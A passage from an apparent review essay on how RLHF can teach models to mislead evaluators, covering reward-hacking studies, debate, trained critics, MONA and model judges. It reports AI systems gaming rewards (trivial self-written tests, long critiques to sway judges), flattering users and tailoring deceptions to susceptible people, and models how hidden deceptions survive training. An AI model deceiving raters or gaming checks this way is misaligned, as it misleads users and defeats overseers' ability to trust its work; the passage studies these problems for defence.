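The comparison with hurried humans is partly fair, because reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour and the judges had three minutes. But a hurried judge can look up a quotation or search for a name, whereas this reward model couldn't check anything. Chandna and colleagues add that judges without the full text had other help in the earlier work the design was based on, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply also doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the story.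 A company that wanted correct answers would fix that.

The re-examination reran only one of the three set-ups and included no human judges. Wen and colleagues had claimed that people approve more wrong answers after training, which can happen whether accuracy falls, stays the same or rises. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its wrong answers.

Suppose the false positive rate rose as much in the corrected experiment as in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wrong answers would be harder to catch, but there would be fewer of them, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

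The programming result has been challenged less, mainly because nobody has rerun the experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. However, the starting model could already solve about 35% of the problems, so training had correct programs to reinforce. The reward was also openly weak, because any program that passed the two easiest tests got full marks. The result is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when training rewards passing superficial checks like the ones people make, but it does not measure the effects of RLHF as companies practise it.

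Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They think this behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback, possibly including GPT-4o. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about training on feedback from paid annotators, and think its flaws probably inflated the effect.

### Systems built to influence people

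Other experiments have tested machines designed to influence human decisions. In a 2020 study in *PNAS*, Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against models of how people make choices, and it then steered real participants towards target choices. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a strategy learned from an artificial stand-in for people also worked on people.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

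These results make it harder to argue that human judgement is too robust or complicated for a machine to exploit, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit it. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary the explicit goal of steering people, whereas a policy in RLHF may never learn to steer anyone if it can earn its reward by being right. The participants were also making their own choices, not grading work against a standard.

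Persuasion can improve people's judgments as well as mislead them. A person who donates after hearing a good argument may have made a better decision than before, and an assistant that explains a correct answer persuasively makes its rater more accurate. Ratings go wrong only when a model becomes more persuasive about its mistakes. To find out whether ordinary training has this effect, researchers would have to repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with a policy that can do the task, a reward model that can see the evidence, and new human judges.

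## How a human evaluator differs from a fixed scoring rule

A game's points counter gives the same behaviour the same score every time. A person may see through a trick and mark it down heavily, change her mind about what counts as good work, or get help with a difficult judgement. Different people also fall for different tricks. These differences can make human error harder to exploit, but none does so reliably.

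### When deception pays

Suppose honest work earns a policy 0.6 on average, deception that the rater misses earns 1, and deception that she catches earns −1. If she catches a share d of all deceptions, the average reward for deceiving her is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

Suppose an honest answer earns 0.6, undetected deception earns 1, and caught deception earns −1. If the rater catches a fraction d of deceptions, deception earns 1 − 2d on average, which exceeds 0.6 only when d is below 20%. If caught deception earns 0 instead, the average is 1 − d, which exceeds 0.6 when d is below 40%. A rater who catches only one deception in four can therefore still make deception score worse than honesty, provided she gives the one she catches −1 rather than 0.

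A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. With a penalty of −9, deception scores higher on average than honest work only if raters catch less than 4% of it. But if raters also mistake 10% of honest answers for deception, honest work averages −0.36 under the same penalty, and the threshold rises to almost 14%.

The threshold also depends on how much reward honest work earns. On a task so hard that honest work earns only 0.2, deception earns more unless raters catch at least 40% of it, even if caught deception earns −1. Deception is probably also hardest to catch on such tasks.

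RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which don't record how strongly a rater disapproves. If raters who miss a deception always prefer it to the honest answer, and raters who catch it never do, the deception wins most comparisons when fewer than half of the raters catch it. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues' judges caught more than half of the model's wrong answers before RLHF but not after.

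### The deceptions that training keeps

The calculation above treats the detection rate as fixed, but that rate falls if training keeps whatever the raters miss, as Tyre argues in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. He calls this adverse selection.

In an invented example, 80% of a policy's answers are honest, 18% contain a crude deception that raters catch 60% of the time, and 2% contain a subtle one that they catch 10% of the time. If deception earns −1 when caught and 1 when missed, the crude kind averages −0.2 and the subtle kind 0.8. Raters catch 55% of all deceptions, far above the 20% threshold, so deception earns less than honesty on average. The table applies the earlier e^(kr) formula, with r as the average reward for each kind of answer.

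| Optimisation strength k | Deceptive answers | Share of deceptions that raters catch | Answers with a deception that raters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 10% | 14% |
| 20 | 58% | 10% | 52% |

Moderate training, at strength 5, makes the policy deceive less often and reduces the number of deceptions that raters miss. At strength 10, the policy still deceives less often than it did at the start, but raters miss more deceptions. A developer who counted only the deceptions that raters caught would see them fall from 11 per 100 answers to fewer than 2, and might conclude that training had made the policy honest.

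The result of training therefore depends on how often raters catch the best-hidden deception the policy can reach, and the average detection rate can be very misleading. If raters caught the subtle kind 25% of the time, it would earn 0.5 and training would remove it too. Tyre's argument doesn't establish how well hidden the available deceptions are. The detection rate fell in Wen and colleagues' experiment, as he would predict, but flaws in that experiment probably inflated the effect.

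### Asking people again after each round

A frozen reward model gives a trick the same score every time, but a person who has found out how the trick works can mark it down in the next round of training.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a procedure for making such corrections. It starts with a scoring formula that somebody has written by hand, and learns a correction to add to it:

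repaired reward = original formula + correction

In each round, the procedure trains a policy on the current reward and pairs the policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. An evaluator chooses the better run in each pair, and the procedure uses these choices to update the correction. If the original formula ranked a pair correctly, the update is designed to leave the scores unchanged. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the update favors lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's score. The researchers chose this rule because most known cases of reward hacking involve formulas that give scores that are too high.

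The procedure was tested on four simulated tasks with scoring formulas known to go wrong. In one, a formula that rewarded average speed led automated cars to block a motorway entrance so that no others could join. In another, a formula that left out the political cost of lockdowns produced a policy that kept strict restrictions in place when infections were low. The other two tasks were giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes in a simple grid world.

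Averaged over three runs, the repaired rewards did at least as well on all four tasks as every alternative tested, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons. On three tasks, the procedure beat all the alternatives after only two updates. The resulting policies also outperformed the reference policies, so the runs used for comparison didn't have to be very good.

However, the repair didn't always last. When the researchers trained policies on the repaired reward for longer, performance held up or improved on the traffic and lockdown tasks but eventually got worse on the insulin task, apparently because further optimisation led the policy to exploit errors that the comparisons hadn't corrected.

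A program, rather than a person, answered the questions, using the true reward with some random noise. The experiment therefore shows that fresh comparisons can repair a bad formula if the evaluator has no systematic errors. That condition matters in the tomato task, where the original formula goes wrong because the tomatoes look watered whenever the agent stands on a particular square. A person who judged the tomatoes by their appearance would make the same mistake, so her answers would not correct it.

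A human evaluator has to discover her mistake before she can revise her standards. Sometimes changing what she sees is enough, as when OpenAI added lines to help people judge the robot hand's depth. But users had approved of GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI corrected it only after the release had drawn attention to the problem.

### Unknown annotators and familiar users

During ordinary RLHF, a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so a trick has to work on most annotators to earn more reward on average than honest work. With the rewards used earlier (1 for fooling an annotator, −1 for being caught and 0.6 for honest work), it has to fool more than 80% of them.

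Suppose there are ten tricks, and each fools a different tenth of the annotators. If a trick scores +1 with annotators it fools and −1 with the rest, its average score with a randomly chosen annotator is −0.8. Training therefore removes all ten tricks, even though every annotator would fall for one of them.

The same ten tricks can earn more than honest work when the raters are users, because a chatbot can read their messages and may have notes from earlier conversations. Suppose 90% of the people whom a trick fools mention a certain interest, compared with 2% of everyone else. Then the trick fools 83% of the people who mention that interest. Using it only on them earns an average of 0.67, slightly more than honest work. If each trick has a similar cue, the chatbot can deceive about nine in ten people by choosing the right trick for each. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target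 a small group of simulated users in this way.

Training on annotators' ratings therefore protects against tricks that depend on one person's quirks, but not against errors that nearly everyone makes. Annotators for the same project often share instructions, time limits and sources of information, which can lead very different people to miss the same things. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, a confident tone led crowd-workers to miss factual errors. An assistant that learns to exploit a widely shared error will also mislead more of its users than one that exploits a rare quirk.

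When crowd-workers both write the request and grade the answer, the request may reveal their opinions or level of knowledge to the policy. The policy could then learn to tailor its answers to individual graders, even without a profile of them.

### Two advisers or one

Developers can also try to make raters better at spotting errors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. That study found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved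 the results. When debaters didn't have this extra information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Carro and colleagues use it to imitate RLHF, where a rater hears only one side.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on the subject and half with sceptical ones. They first decided whether a claim was true, then had three rounds of conversation with either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones, and decided again. The advisers could cite relevant sources, and a single adviser was right about half the time. The study included 448 sessions of each kind.

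Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of their participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. There were 507 participants across five conditions, and each judged only one claim.

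| Topic | Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Unfamiliar science and technology | Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Debate helped people in both studies, and a single adviser did not. The evidence from COVID-19 claims is stronger than that from the later study, where the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of that group's gain could therefore have come from judges who abandoned a false belief and then guessed. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which is too small to show that the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% was better than guessing, or better than that of the group with one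 adviser.

The single-adviser results also show how badly persuasive help can mislead judges. Based on Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth, but only 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. Of the judges who were right at first and then heard the adviser argue for a falsehood, only 49% were still right at the end, and only 40% among those with mainstream views.

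True arguments persuaded judges more often than false ones. A correct adviser changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. But an incorrect adviser still changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right, so the judges were well short of reliable as raters.

A second adviser limited this damage. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23% of the time with a single adviser and 9% of the time with a debate. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate, although they remained overconfident.

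Combining several judges' votes may help further, though Carro and colleagues got their voting results by regrouping judgments they had already collected, not by running a separate trial. When people discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy was about the same before the discussion (63.0%) and after it (62.2%). Independent votes therefore looked more useful than discussion, but a vote can't correct an error that most judges share.

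Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' decisions, so the results show only how people respond to arguments from existing models. Debaters trained to win may find arguments that persuade judges whether or not the arguments are true.

### Critics that train alongside the policy

In principle, a trained critic can counter adverse selection. As a policy's mistakes become harder to spot, the critic gains more from learning to spot them, so its detection rate needn't fall.

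Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a model as the judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings). A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model answered mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answers were right. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

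Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but with it the solver stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters when developers have no correct answers for measuring accuracy and so can't tell when to stop training.

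The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every contest, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this sort of exploitation probably happens by default. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented it but left the critic less room to explain a difficult point. Kenton and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

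This is encouraging evidence that an opponent can protect a weak evaluator during training, but we can't yet assume it would protect people in the same way. A human judge might grow suspicious of a critic that objects to everything, or might stop reading the critiques. People can also lose patience with correct objections, and a critic trained on their verdicts would learn from that impatience too.

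### Approval before the outcome

Some exploits take several steps, and the early ones make the later ones hard to evaluate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose having an overseer approve each step before anyone knows how it turned out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA give a step different amounts of credit:

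ordinary credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + the overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

In one experiment comparing MONA with ordinary training, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write valid but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. It scored highly on its own tests and badly on a separate set. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on the separate ones.

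Suppose, with invented numbers, that trivial and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being valid, and that the code written next earns an average of 10 points on trivial tests and 6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training counts those later points, so it credits the trivial tests with 11 points and the thorough ones with 7. MONA replaces the later points with the overseer's approval. If she expects thorough tests to be useful and gives them 3 points, and gives trivial tests none, the thorough tests get 4 points and the trivial ones get 1. She only has to avoid approving of the step that makes later cheating possible, even if she doesn't recognise the plan to cheat.

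Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA, a policy choosing one step has no incentive to influence rewards at later steps. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current step, so MONA can't prevent sycophancy in a single answer, where flattery earns approval immediately. MONA also relies on the evaluator's foresight, which people often lack. For example, a customer may give a shopping assistant full marks and regret the purchase a week later.

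MONA has a drawback even when the overseer's approval is accurate. A policy can't learn a strategy, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, unless the overseer happens to approve of each step. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems much more capable than people, and don't recommend it for today's systems.

MONA is also hard to reconcile with revising standards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) highlights a problem that the original researchers left open. The more approval depends on the outcomes a policy has achieved, the weaker MONA's guarantees may become, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. But overseers also use outcomes to learn that they approved of the wrong things. An overseer who never learned from outcomes would repeat her mistakes, while adjusting her approval after every result would again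 reward plans that only appear to turn out well.

### What model judges miss

A model judge would avoid the cost of human ratings and some human weaknesses. Models can also be more accurate. After debates on the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues' model judges with human-like backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Without an assigned belief, Carro and colleagues' commercial models were right 85–93% of the time on the unfamiliar topics before seeing any debate. This was far better than any group of people in the study, although the researchers had chosen about half of those people because they held a false belief.

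Debate had mixed effects on these models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and discussion between copies of the same model could make their judgments worse. In panels of three copies, a judge that was alone in defending the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge alone in defending the wrong answer. Judges defending the wrong answer gave it up more often when the panels combined different models.

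People may also have information that a model judge lacks. A user who has run a program knows whether it worked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied complaints users made while talking to chatbots. They excluded complaints about personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, and kept 1,000 that should apply to anyone with the same question. A model then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model checked whether each revision had solved the problem.

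| Answers to revise | Model revising them | Solved without the complaint | Solved with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| From real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |
| Deliberately damaged | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Deliberately damaged | Smaller | 43% | 78% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. In the real conversations where only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. They found that the judge tended to reward changes of style over corrections of content. Training on its preferences could therefore discourage the revisions that users needed.

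When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions of damaged answers, it chose correctly in 88% of the cases where it had been able to fix the answer without help, but in only 72% of those where it had needed the complaint. A model judge may therefore be least reliable on the problems that a similar policy can't solve.

The figures for real conversations deserve some caution. A revision written with the complaint in view has an obvious advantage when the test is whether it addresses that complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the model that decided which problems had been solved, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 for the damaged answers, but a model had written the complaints about those. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

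Developers could lose useful information by ignoring users, even though users' approval can teach a model to flatter them. A complaint is often safer to learn from than a thumbs-up, because it identifies a fault that someone else can check. But users complain only about faults they notice, so a model trained simply to avoid complaints can still be rewarded for hiding its mistakes.
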